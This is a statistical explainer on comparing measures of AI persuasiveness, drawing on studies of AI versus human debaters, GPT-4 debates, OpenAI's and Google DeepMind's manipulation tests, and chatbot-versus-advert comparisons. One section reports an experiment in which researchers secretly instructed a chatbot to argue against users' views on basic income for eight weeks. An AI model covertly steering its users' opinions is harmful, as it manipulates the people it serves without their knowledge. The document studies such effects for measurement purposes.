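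Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed made much more difference, cutting its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So its advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, and may not carry over to settings where both sides get the same number of words.

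The AI's advantage looks larger when measured by the share of opponents won over (48%, against 24% to 34% for the human groups). Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure. In the example at the start of this section, if ratings correlate at 0.8, an AI with a 5-point lead would win over 39% of opponents and the human 30% (calculated here). The actual gap was 16.5 percentage points, probably in part because the AI's lead was bigger among people who initially agreed less (8.7 scale points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 at the 75th).

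Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers surveyed listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

### Why no human beat the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters counted twice, and none exceeded the AI's average. This is compatible with a probability of superiority of 55% to 59% because that measure compares individual listeners, and the human's listener ends up higher in more than 40% of random pairings.

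Both can be true because listeners differ far more than persuaders do. A listener's final opinion depends mostly on what they thought before, so a single conversation reveals little about who is the better persuader. Over many conversations, the differences between listeners average out. Hackenburg and colleagues put the SD of human persuaders' true effects at about 0.7 points, so a lead of 5 points is about seven SDs. With that lead, the AI would beat almost any human on average, but it would win only slightly more than half the time if we compared one random listener from each.

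The 0.7 is an uncertain estimate for elite debaters because it is pooled across all the human groups. The researchers used the pooled figure because their model had found no variation among debaters. Tournament winners seem to have varied more. The researchers estimated a 0.09% chance that a new winner would exceed the AI, which implies an SD of about 2 points (calculated here). Even with that SD, a 5-point lead would put the AI above 99% of tournament winners.

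The individual estimates are weaker evidence than the number 318 suggests. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so a debater's raw average could easily be several points too high or too low. The researchers therefore used a standard method to pull each person's estimate towards their group's average. The pull is stronger when persuaders seem to differ less. With an SD of 0.7 between persuaders and a residual SD of 15 between listeners, a debater whose raw average was 10 points above the group's would get an estimate only 0.4 points above it (calculated here).

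This explains why the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7. When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the pulling, three estimates were significantly above the AI's. If all 318 persuaders had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates. So there is no sign of a human who could match the AI, but one exceptional debater with 18 conversations would be hard to detect.

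### "More than three times" as effective

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues use these figures to describe the AI as more than three times as effective.

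The AI's effect was 3.2 times the canvassers', but the canvassers' effect is uncertain, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Dividing the AI's effect of 21.3 pence by each end gives ratios from 1.8 to 14. That range is somewhat too wide because both effects are measured against the same control group, so unusually high donations in that group would make both effects too small. Allowing for this and for the uncertainty in the AI's effect gives a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 11.5 (calculated here from the published intervals). The AI was very probably at least twice as effective, but "more than three times" is only the best guess.

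The difference between the two, 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, is much better established and doesn't depend on the small control group of 341 people. A fundraiser could also multiply it by the number of conversations to estimate the extra money, which isn't possible with the ratio alone.

Readers can easily mistake a ratio of effects for a ratio of donations. If people in the control group had given 30 pence on average (an invented figure), the AI's listeners would have given 51.3 pence and the canvassers' 36.6. The AI's effect would still be 3.2 times the canvassers', but its listeners would have given only 1.4 times as much money.

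The ratio between two effects can also grow while the difference between them shrinks. Among people who later answered the follow-up survey, AI's effect right after the conversations about policy was 1.8 times the human persuaders' effect. Months later, AI's effect was almost five times the human effect (1.9 against 0.4 points), although the difference had shrunk by about three quarters. By then the interval for the human effect included zero, so the ratio has no meaningful upper limit.

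### What "64.4% of the time" means

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment that produced one of the best-known figures about AI persuasion. In it, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023, for ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic and a side. In some debates, the opponent received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured whether they had moved towards their opponent's side.

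When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of ending with higher agreement were 81.2% higher than after a debate between two people, with an interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% chance is odds of 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, which is a 55% chance. The same increase in odds has a smaller effect on the share of people when the starting share is very low or very high:

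| Share above a given answer after a human debate | Share after a debate with personalized GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 40% | 55% |
| 80% | 88% |

These rows are calculated here for illustration. None of them shows an 81% rise in the share of people persuaded.

Salvi and colleagues also say that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". This figure matches the odds ratio divided by one plus itself (1.812 / 2.812). It is a win rate that excludes ties, so 50% would mean no difference. It isn't the share of opponents GPT-4 persuaded, and no participant debated both GPT-4 and a human on the same topic.

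The 64.4% figure is somewhat high even as a win rate, because the formula is exact only when there are two possible answers, and here there were five. If all five were equally common after human debates, the same odds ratio would give about 62% with ties left out and 59% with each tie counted as half a win (calculated here). The uncertainty is larger than either adjustment, since applying the formula to the ends of the published interval gives 56% to 72%.

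A simpler analysis in the same paper puts the advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 scale points, with an interval from 3 to 15. This advantage is relative to human debaters, not to having no debate. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent's side and towards the side they had been told to argue for. The average human effect was therefore negative, so a ratio of effects would make no sense.

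The experiment doesn't establish that personalization helped GPT-4. Without personal information, GPT-4 was not clearly better than humans, with odds 21.9% higher and an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%. Many readers took this as proof that personalization had made the difference, and the original paper reported a significant gap between the two versions of GPT-4 (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error and corrected the value to P = 0.07, with an interval for the gap from −2.9% to 127.6%. The correction doesn't overturn the main comparison with humans.

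### From Reddit percentiles to baselines without AI

AI developers have compared their models with humans in several of these ways. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that conversations with GPT-4o's voice version affected opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. OpenAI also compared text from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The AI's text was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. A count like this doesn't show how large each difference was or how much of it was due to chance.

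OpenAI then collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum r/ChangeMyView, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked human evaluators to rate each reply from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, it calculated the probability that evaluators rate a random AI reply above a random human one, which it called a percentile. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80% and 90%. OpenAI concluded that the models were not clearly superhuman, a level it associated with scores well above 95%.

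Ars Technica reported the test under the headline "OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users". The percentile is a probability of superiority that compares replies, not users. A model would score 82% if half its replies beat every human reply and the other half beat only 64% of them. The ratings also came from evaluators rather than the people whose views the replies were meant to change, so we don't know how many deltas the AI would have earned.

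If ratings follow a bell curve, an 82% win rate corresponds to a d of 1.3 (calculated here), larger than any effect on beliefs so far in this report. But this d is in SDs of the evaluators' ratings. Evaluators can rate a model's arguments far above those of humans even when the model is only slightly better at changing minds, as the small differences between human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest.

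Google's more recent tests for harmful manipulation instead compare its models with a baseline without generative AI and with its own earlier models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than the baseline, but not significantly better than earlier models. Google DeepMind described the method in March 2026. Some participants get the non-AI baseline, and others talk to an AI that steers them, explicitly or not. The researchers then measure participants' attitudes and behaviour.

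This design shows whether the AI changes people more than they would change without it, which matters more for judging harm than whether it is more persuasive than a Reddit user. But readers can easily mistake "no significant uplift versus prior models" for evidence that a model is a weak persuader. If the earlier models could already out-argue champion debaters, a new one could match them and still be dangerous.

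Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it tracks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the company published only a short summary of its safety-framework tests, which *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes. Without averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, outsiders can't compare the model's persuasiveness with that of humans or anything else.

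## Converting one measure into another

The averages, the SD and the cut-off are enough to calculate most of the other measures in the running example. The table below collects the formulas from the previous sections and adds a few new ones. p_C and p_T are the shares of the control and treated groups above the cut-off, and r is the correlation between first and final ratings. Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so it turns a share of people into a distance in SDs. For example, Φ⁻¹(34.5%) is −0.4.

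| From | To | Formula | Also needed | Assumption | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on a rating scale | Scale points | 100 × steps / (maximum − minimum) | Ends of the scale | Equal steps | 0.4 steps on a five-step scale → 10 points |
| Scale points | d | points / SD | SD | None | 10 → 0.40 |
| d_z (uses the SD of changes) | d | d_z × √(2(1 − r)) | r | Same SD before and after | 0.63 → 0.40, if r is 0.8 |
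| d | Crossing effect | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_C) + d) − p_C | p_C | Bell curves with equal SDs | 0.40 → 15.5 percentage points |
| Both shares | d | Φ⁻¹(p_T) − Φ⁻¹(p_C) | Nothing | Bell curves with equal SDs | 34.5% and 50% → 0.40 |
| Odds ratio | d | ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π | Nothing | Logistic curves with equal SDs | 1.90 → 0.35 |
| Crossing effect | Persuasion rate | effect / (1 − p_C) | p_C | Everyone got the message and it drove nobody away | 15.5 points → 24% |
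| Crossing effect | People treated per extra supporter | 1 / effect | Nothing | None | 15.5 points → 6.5 people |
| d | Probability of superiority | Φ(d / √2) | Nothing | Bell curves with equal SDs | 0.40 → 61% |

The conversion share is missing because it has no short formula. Calculating it requires the starting averages, the correlation between ratings and an assumption about how the two ratings vary together.

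### Which conversions can be reversed

A difference in scale points can be converted to d, and back, if the standard deviation is known. d can also be converted to the probability of superiority, and back, if the scores are normally distributed.

A crossing effect can't be converted back to standard deviations without the starting percentage. A rise of 15.5 percentage points is equivalent to 0.40 SD if it starts from 34.5%, but 0.82 SD if it starts from 5%. An abstract that gives only the rise therefore doesn't contain enough information for the conversion. A persuasion rate also can't be converted without the control group's share.

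Even with both shares, a reader must assume how the answers are distributed to recover d, because many different sets of ratings have 34.5% of people above 50.

### From an odds ratio to d

Some papers report only an odds ratio, which is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. In the running example, the odds of being above 50 are 0.526 for controls (34.5 / 65.5) and 1 for treated people, so the odds ratio is 1.90. Hasselblad and Hedges proposed a way to convert this into d in 1995, and Chinn described it again in 2000:

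d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and √3 / π is about 0.551. The logarithm of 1.90 is 0.643, so the formula gives d = 0.35, although the true value is 0.40.

The formula is too low here because it assumes that answers follow a logistic curve. This looks like a bell curve but has a sharper peak and longer tails. With more people packed around the middle, a smaller shift would be enough to carry 15.5% of them across, so the formula infers a smaller shift. Further out, the error goes the other way:

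| Cut-off | Controls above | Treated above | Odds ratio | d from the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 1.90 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 8.1% | 15.9% | 2.15 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 2.49 | 0.50 |

All three rows describe the same 10-point shift. R Documentation's *or2smd*, the manual page for a function that does this conversion, also describes David Cox's version, which assumes normal distributions. Cox's version divides the logarithm by 1.65, which gives 0.39 at the midpoint but 0.55 at a cut-off of 90. If a paper prints both shares, it is better to use the conversion table's row that starts from shares, which gives 0.40 at every cut-off in this example.

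A reader can also multiply the standard error of the log odds ratio by 0.551 to get the standard error of d. With 400 people per group, the confidence interval for the converted 0.35 runs from about 0.20 to 0.51. This interval includes the true 0.40, but it doesn't account for the error from assuming the wrong curve.

The conversion doesn't suit every odds ratio. In *Converting between SMDs and ORs for meta-analysis of prognostic fators*, a post to a statistics mailing list, Pustejovsky (2024) explained that it is meant for comparing two groups on the chance that an underlying score exceeds a fixed threshold. An odds ratio for each extra year of age, for example, is a different kind of quantity. Converting an odds ratio that adjusts for people's first ratings can also mislead, because the result is closer to an effect in residual SDs. In the running example, with ratings that correlate at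 0.8, the result would be about 0.6.

### Testing the formula for shares on real patients

Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested the formula that turns d into a crossing effect. They used individual records from 4,278 patients in ten trials of schizophrenia drugs. They counted how many patients had improved by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and compared those counts with the formula's predictions.

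They also tested a rival method from Kraemer and Kupfer, which takes the chance that a random treated patient does better than a random control patient and subtracts the chance of doing worse. That needs only d, so it gives the same answer wherever the cut-off is. Here are some results for the drug olanzapine against a placebo, where d was 0.34. Furukawa and Leucht give the number of patients treated per extra success, and the table converts this to percentage points:

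| Improvement that counts as a success | Success on placebo | Actual gain | Formula with the control share | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 16.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 26% | 14.9 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 50% | 16% | 9.0 | 9.6 | 18.9 |
| 70% | 6% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 18.9 |

Across all the comparisons, the formula's estimate fell within the 95% interval of the actual result 35 times out of 36, and the rival method's estimate did so 20 times. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the 36 checks reuse the same patients at different cut-offs, many of the intervals are very wide, and Furukawa devised the formula himself. But the actual gain fell by three quarters as the cut-off rose, and no method that ignores the cut-off could have predicted that.

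In the running example, the rival method gives 61% minus 39%, or 22 percentage points, instead of 15.5. This is a legitimate measure of how often treated people score higher, but not of the number of extra supporters.

*Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* has tables for looking up the difference in shares for a given d and control share, so readers don't have to calculate it. It also cites a review that found that most patients and health professionals understand counts out of 100 best. The running example would then read "about 50 supporters in every 100 people instead of 34 or 35".

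### Eight weeks of covert persuasion in three units

Velez and colleagues published their basic income results in several units, so their experiment is a good test of the formulas on attitudes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and gave them a chatbot the researchers had built, with web search, voice and file uploads. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment so that they would become familiar with it and perhaps trust it. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

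The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against 1,422 participants' views on basic income, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 participants used an ordinary version throughout, and the remaining 632 also used the ordinary version until the final survey. During that survey, those 632 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

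Velez and colleagues measured the covert effect by comparing the first group with the other two before the survey chat. They measured the effect of the open conversation by comparing the third group with the second after the chat.

| Unit | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDs | 0.034 | 0.36 | about 10 |
| Steps on a five-step scale | 0.05 | 0.49 | about 10 |
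| Scale points (calculated here) | about 1 | about 12 | about 10 |
| Hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 | about 21 |

The chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of the covert group, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform partway through to create more openings. When basic income came up, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

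The 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who heard the argument at least once. That gives 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The division assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument. This conversion is useful when two studies differ in how many people received the message, but it doesn't adjust for the difference between a passing remark and a full conversation.

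The last column of the table is very weak evidence that open persuasion has an extra advantage on votes. The 95% interval for the covert effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Dividing 21 by the upper end gives a ratio of about 6, and because the interval includes zero, the ratio has no upper limit. The ratio of 10 in SDs is also uncertain, since the covert effect could be as high as 0.069 SD (a ratio of about 5) or roughly zero. Both ratios are compatible with the same underlying advantage.

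### Why 21 percentage points is more than the curve allows

A shift in a bell curve carries the most people across a cut-off when the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. The crossing effect can then be at most:

largest crossing effect = 2Φ(d / 2) − 1

The open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD would allow a change of at most about 14 percentage points, well short of the 21 for the vote. Reaching 21 would take a shift of at least 0.53 SD. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the upper end of the open conversation's interval, 0.41 SD, would allow only 16.3 points, while the interval for the vote starts at 16.9.

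The covert result fits the formula, which allows a change of up to 1.4 points for an effect of 0.034 SD. So something about the open result, or about how the two measures capture it, must violate the formula's assumptions. Several features of the experiment's methods could explain why.

One is the SD of about 1.36 steps behind the 0.36, which covers supporters and opponents together and so includes the distance between the two groups. But the chatbot argued against the position with supporters and for it with opponents, so the crossing effect depends on the spread within each group.

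If the two camps' averages were 2.2 steps apart and 63% of people were in the supporters' camp, the SD within each camp would be about 0.86 steps. The same 0.49-step movement would then be 0.57 SD, which would allow a crossing effect of up to 22 points. But the 2.2 is invented, and the effect would reach 22 points only if both camps were ideally placed around the cut-off, so this reason probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

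Counting neutral answers as votes against the proposal probably accounts for more of it. If the chatbot moves 25 of 100 supporters from "support" to "neutral", the supporters' average falls by 0.25 steps, or 0.18 SD, and the proposal loses 25 votes. If it moves 25 of 100 opponents from "oppose" to "neutral", the opponents' average rises by the same amount, but the proposal gains no votes.

At the start, about 60% of participants supported basic income, 33% opposed it and 7% were neutral. The open conversation also moved supporters further than opponents (0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD). A coding rule that favours arguments against the proposal could therefore affect many answers. Velez and colleagues list the coding as a departure from their registered plan, which hadn't specified how to split the answers. They present the vote as an analysis they added afterwards.

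The vote is also based on a single question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month. The 0.36 SD figure averages that question with two others, one of which asks whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough income to live on. Someone could accept the chatbot's case against a universal payment and still support that guarantee. If answers to the $1,500 question shifted more than answers to the other two, the average would understate the shift behind the vote.

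Finally, the 21 points measure how far the chatbot moved people away from their existing views, not a swing for or against basic income. The researchers scored each answer towards whichever side the chatbot had argued. If about 63% of people heard arguments against the proposal, 37% heard arguments for it, and both groups shifted by 21 points, the movements would mostly cancel out, and overall support would fall by only about 6 points (calculated here). A campaign that wanted basic income to pass would need to know the effect of arguing for it, separately for supporters, opponents and people in between.

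### When answers don't follow a bell curve

Ratings on a scale with fixed ends can't follow a bell curve exactly. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), part of a handbook for reviewers of medical trials, describes a rough check for skew, or lopsidedness. The check divides the distance from the average rating to the nearest end of the scale by the SD. A result below 2 means the ratings are probably skewed, and a result below 1 means they almost certainly are.

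The running example fails this test. Its control group has a mean of 40 and an SD of 25, so the mean is 1.6 SDs above zero, the bottom of the scale. A normal distribution with those values would put 5.5% of people below zero. This matters little for the crossing effect at 50, which is far from zero, but it is a reason not to take the example's decimals literally.

The formula works less well for the conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*. They started at 80.5 on average, and their published effect implies an SD of about 15, so the check gives 1.3. The conversation's effect was 0.88 SD, and 1.5% of controls ended below the midpoint. From those two figures, the formula predicts that about 10% of treated believers would end below it, but 23.1% did. Converting the two shares back into an effect size gives 1.43 SD, and the odds-ratio formula gives 1.64, nearly twice the published figure (all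 calculated here).

This is probably because the conversations spread out people's belief scores. Some believers dropped their theory altogether while others hardly moved, and a bell curve shifted down the scale without changing shape doesn't account for the first group. The formula does better in the first experiment of Costello and colleagues' 2024 paper but is still too low, predicting 20% below the midpoint when the actual figure was 27.4%.

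If opinions have two peaks, the error can be much bigger and in the other direction. Suppose half the population is clustered around 25 on the scale and half around 75, each with an SD of 8. The overall SD is about 26, almost the same as in the running example, so readers couldn't tell the two distributions apart from a paper that printed only averages and SDs. A message that moves everybody up by 10 points has an effect of 0.38 SD. The formula predicts a crossing effect of 15 percentage points, but the true one is 1.5, because hardly anybody started near the midpoint.

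A cluster of answers at the midpoint has the opposite effect. If 10% of people answer exactly 50 and a message moves each of them to 51, the share above 50 rises by 10 percentage points while the average rises by 0.1. Sliders that start at 50 make this problem more likely.

The ends of the scale affect effects measured in scale points more than those measured in shares of people. Suppose a message would move average opinion from 70 to 80, with an SD of 25, but any answer above 100 is recorded as 100. The recorded averages would be 68.6 and 77.0, so the measured effect would be 8.4 points instead of 10. The crossing effect at 50 wouldn't change, because answers capped at 100 are still above 50.

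A large sample doesn't solve any of this, because the conversions depend on how the individual answers are distributed. Deeks and colleagues rightly note that skew is unimportant for analysing averages in very large studies, since the average of thousands of answers is approximately normally distributed even if the answers aren't. But with 100,000 participants from the two-peaked population, researchers would know the 10-point effect very precisely and the formula would still be wrong by a factor of ten.

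So a converted figure is most reliable when the two groups have similar SDs, the averages are well away from the ends of the scale, and the control group's share above the cut-off is somewhere in the middle. When a paper prints an effect in two units, converting one into the other is a useful check. A mismatch such as the 14 and 21 points above means that the two numbers describe different things, though not necessarily that someone made a mistake.

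### What a paper needs to publish

Readers could do nearly all of these conversions if papers gave a few basic statistics for each group:

- the number of people, and the average and SD of their ratings before and after the message
- the correlation between first and final ratings, or the SD of the changes
- the share of people at each answer, or above several cut-offs on a slider, with neutral answers shown separately
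- the share who actually received the message
- the ends of the scale, and the SD behind any standardized effect

If the persuader argued in both directions, readers need these figures separately for each direction. For win rates, they need the number of wins, losses, ties and refusals.

Furukawa and Leucht made a similar request in medicine, asking trials to report the control group's success rate at several cut-offs. For attitudes on a five-step scale, researchers could do something even simpler and print one table per group that counts how many people gave each combination of first and final answer. From the 50 numbers in two 25-cell tables, a reader could calculate, without assuming a bell curve, the average movement, every version of d, the crossing effect under any treatment of neutral answers, the conversion share, the odds ratio and the probability of superiority. For the $1,500 question,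 two such tables for each direction of argument would show how many of the 21 points came from supporters who had only slipped to "neutral".

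## Why the same measure differs between studies

Two studies can report effects in the same unit and still give different numbers for equally persuasive messages, because the results also depend on whom the researchers recruited, which side the persuader took, what the control group did, and when people answered the questions. Converting effects to a common unit doesn't correct for these differences in design.

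Suppose the message in the running example moves every listener one sixth of the way towards the end of the scale it argues for. Someone at 10 moves to 25, someone at 70 moves to 75, and the average rises from 40 to 50, as before. (This would also narrow the spread of answers a little, which doesn't matter here.) If researchers changed one feature of the study at a time, they would get these results:

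| Design | Measured effect (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Original study | 10 |
| Only people who start below 50 take part | 12.3 |
| Everyone hears arguments against their own view | 11.9 |
| Participants start at 70 on average instead of 40 | 5 |
| The control group hears an equally good message for the other side | 16.7 |
| Researchers wait until two thirds of the effect has faded | 3.3 |

The message is equally persuasive in every row. A study that admitted only opponents and measured them immediately would report 12.3 points, while one whose participants started at 70 and answered weeks later would report 1.7.

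### How much the design matters in real studies

Real listeners don't follow a one-sixth rule, but their starting attitudes matter a lot. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their starting view and got three very different effects on the same 0–100 question:

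| Starting view | What the researchers compared | Effect (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | Chatbot arguing for the measure, against a control condition | 14.8 |
| Strongly in favour | Chatbot arguing against the measure, against a control condition | 5.6 |
| In between | Chatbot arguing for the measure, against one arguing against it | 22.7 |

The 22.7-point figure is the largest partly because two chatbots were moving people in opposite directions. If their effects were equal, each moved people by about 11.4 points (calculated here). Strong supporters moved less than strong opponents. Lack of room on the scale can't explain this, because the chatbot was moving both groups away from their own end. The difference is uncertain, though, because there were only 99 strong opponents and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

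The direction of argument also changes the result when the model and the question stay the same. Grok 4 was the only chatbot in both of Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments. In August 2025 it argued to every participant for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants, and raised support by 18.8 percentage points. In November it argued against each participant's existing view, and the effect on the same issue was 12.0 points. The November figure averages the effects of arguing for and against the policy. Across the four models and both issues, chatbots moved opponents of a policy by about 21 percentage points when they argued for it, and moved supporters by about 10 when they argued against it (averages calculated here).

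In Velez and colleagues' experiment on basic income, the open conversation moved supporters almost twice as far as opponents, so opponents of a policy are not always easier to move.

The answer options in a question can also change the measured effect. Lin and colleagues asked Polish participants how they would vote in the first round of the 2025 presidential election, which had many candidates, and in a run-off between the two leading ones. Compared with a chatbot promoting Rafał Trzaskowski, one promoting his rival Karol Nawrocki raised Nawrocki's share by 6.3 percentage points on the first question and 13.3 on the second. Both figures come from the same people and conversations. Someone who prefers a minor candidate can switch to Nawrocki in the run-off question without giving up their favourite.

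Then there is the delay. Before their basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a test in which a chatbot either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account, whenever a participant brought up the subject. The group with the one-sided chatbot was 0.17 SD more favourable to social media during the test, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, by which time the effect was no longer significant. A study that measured only at three weeks would have reported a number about 40% smaller than one that measured during the test. (The effect might also have been different against a chat about something unrelated, because the balanced chatbot gave people arguments too.)

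### Chatbots against political adverts

All these differences apply to the claim that chatbots are more persuasive than political adverts. In *AI can change political opinions*, an article about Lin and colleagues' work and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Petrova (2025) wrote that chatbots often outperform television advertisements.

Lin and colleagues ran experiments before three national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 (fully for one) to 100 (fully for the other). They then had a three-round conversation with an AI that promoted one of the two, and rated their preference again. The effect is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots:

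| Election | Participants | Difference between opposing chatbots (95% interval) | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 scale points (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 |

The Canadian and Polish figures include only participants who talked to the standard chatbot. Others in those experiments talked to restricted versions, such as one that was not allowed to use facts.

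None of the three experiments had a neutral control group, so the last column, calculated for this report, halves the difference to roughly estimate what one chatbot would achieve against a neutral chat. Halving assumes that the two chatbots were equally persuasive.

The advert figures come from two large collections of American experiments. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign. Velez and colleagues describe those adverts' effect on how favourably people saw a candidate as comparable to their covert chatbot's effect of 0.05 steps on a five-step scale, which would be a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale.

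*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The data came from the advert-testing company's complete archive, so the results avoid the usual problem of disappointing experiments going unpublished. The study found small but meaningful differences in how well adverts worked.

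The two sides of this comparison differ in almost every respect:

| | Chatbots | Adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | United States 2024, Canada and Poland 2025 | United States 2016, 2018 and 2020 |
| Control group | Talked to a chatbot for the rival candidate | Saw no political advert |
| Question | One scale running from one candidate to the other | Separate questions on favourability and vote |
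| Exposure | Three rounds of written conversation | A short video |
| Subject | An issue or trait that the participant had called most important | Chosen by the campaign |
| Knowledge of the individual | The AI usually knew the participant's preferred candidate and strength of preference | None |
| Presentation | Participants were told that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental | A visible campaign advert |
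| Participants | Survey-takers who completed a conversation with an AI | Survey-takers who watched a video |
| What the average covers | A few versions of one chatbot design | Many adverts, good and bad |

Several of these differences make the chatbots' effect look larger. The opposing control group roughly doubles it. The scale between two candidates may also increase it, because a single answer records both a gain for one candidate and a loss for the other. Two of the paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, raised this possibility. Lin and colleagues replied that answers to a separate question about voting, which included other candidates and not voting, had moved by a similar amount.

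Other differences make the chatbots' effect look smaller, at least in the United States. About half the participants talked to an AI that promoted the candidate they already preferred, and most of them had little or no room to move further toward that candidate. Half the American conversations were also about the candidates' personal qualities rather than policy. The effect was about 2.0 points for those conversations and 3.8 for the ones about policy (calculated here from the published regression). The Canadian and Polish conversations were all about policy, so 3.8 is the fairer American figure to compare with their 10.0 and 9.9.

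A large gap between countries remains. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a lot about Donald Trump, or that people are harder to persuade in a two-party contest. They also note that the American chatbot's task was confusing, since it had to win over the other side's supporters while discouraging them from voting. Their experiments can't separate these explanations.

For the American presidential race, the chatbots' effect of roughly 1.4 points against a neutral chat is hardly different from the adverts' effect of about 1 point, given how differently the researchers asked the questions. In a draft passage in the peer-review file for their paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues wrote that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional adverts, particularly in the United States.

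The chatbots' effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, but neither country has a suitable benchmark because the adverts used for comparison are American. The effect of an American advert is weak evidence of how far a Canadian advert would move Canadians. If Canadians are easier to persuade, adverts would work better there too.

### Borrowing a benchmark from another study

Chen, Kalla and Le object to this kind of comparison because an advert's effect may not carry over to different participants in a different setting. Their own work shows that the problem can be large. They had no working video of their own on the minimum wage, so they borrowed an estimate from the 2025 paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which a similar video had an effect of 9.7 percentage points.

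The new study took its benchmark from an earlier study that was very similar. Both recruited people through Prolific, used nearly the same survey and shared several researchers. But their samples differed slightly. The new sample was 62% female and 69% white, compared with 57% and 74% in the old one, and there were also slight differences in age, party and ideology.

Chen, Kalla and Le therefore reweighted the old results, counting some participants more heavily so that the old sample resembled the new one. Suppose 40% of the old sample and 50% of the new one were Democrats. Each Democrat in the old sample would count 1.25 times (50 / 40), and everyone else 0.83 times (50 / 60). If the video had moved Democrats by 6 points and others by 12, the estimate would fall from 9.6 points to 9.0.

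In the real data, the estimate of the video advert's effect fell from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead over the advert roughly doubled, from 3.9 to 7.7 points. The chatbots could be described as "40% more persuasive than the advert" or "more than twice as persuasive", depending only on how the old sample is treated (both figures calculated here).

The 5.9 also warrants caution. A fall of almost 40% is surprisingly large given how similar the two samples were. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. Something other than the weights may have changed between the two analyses.

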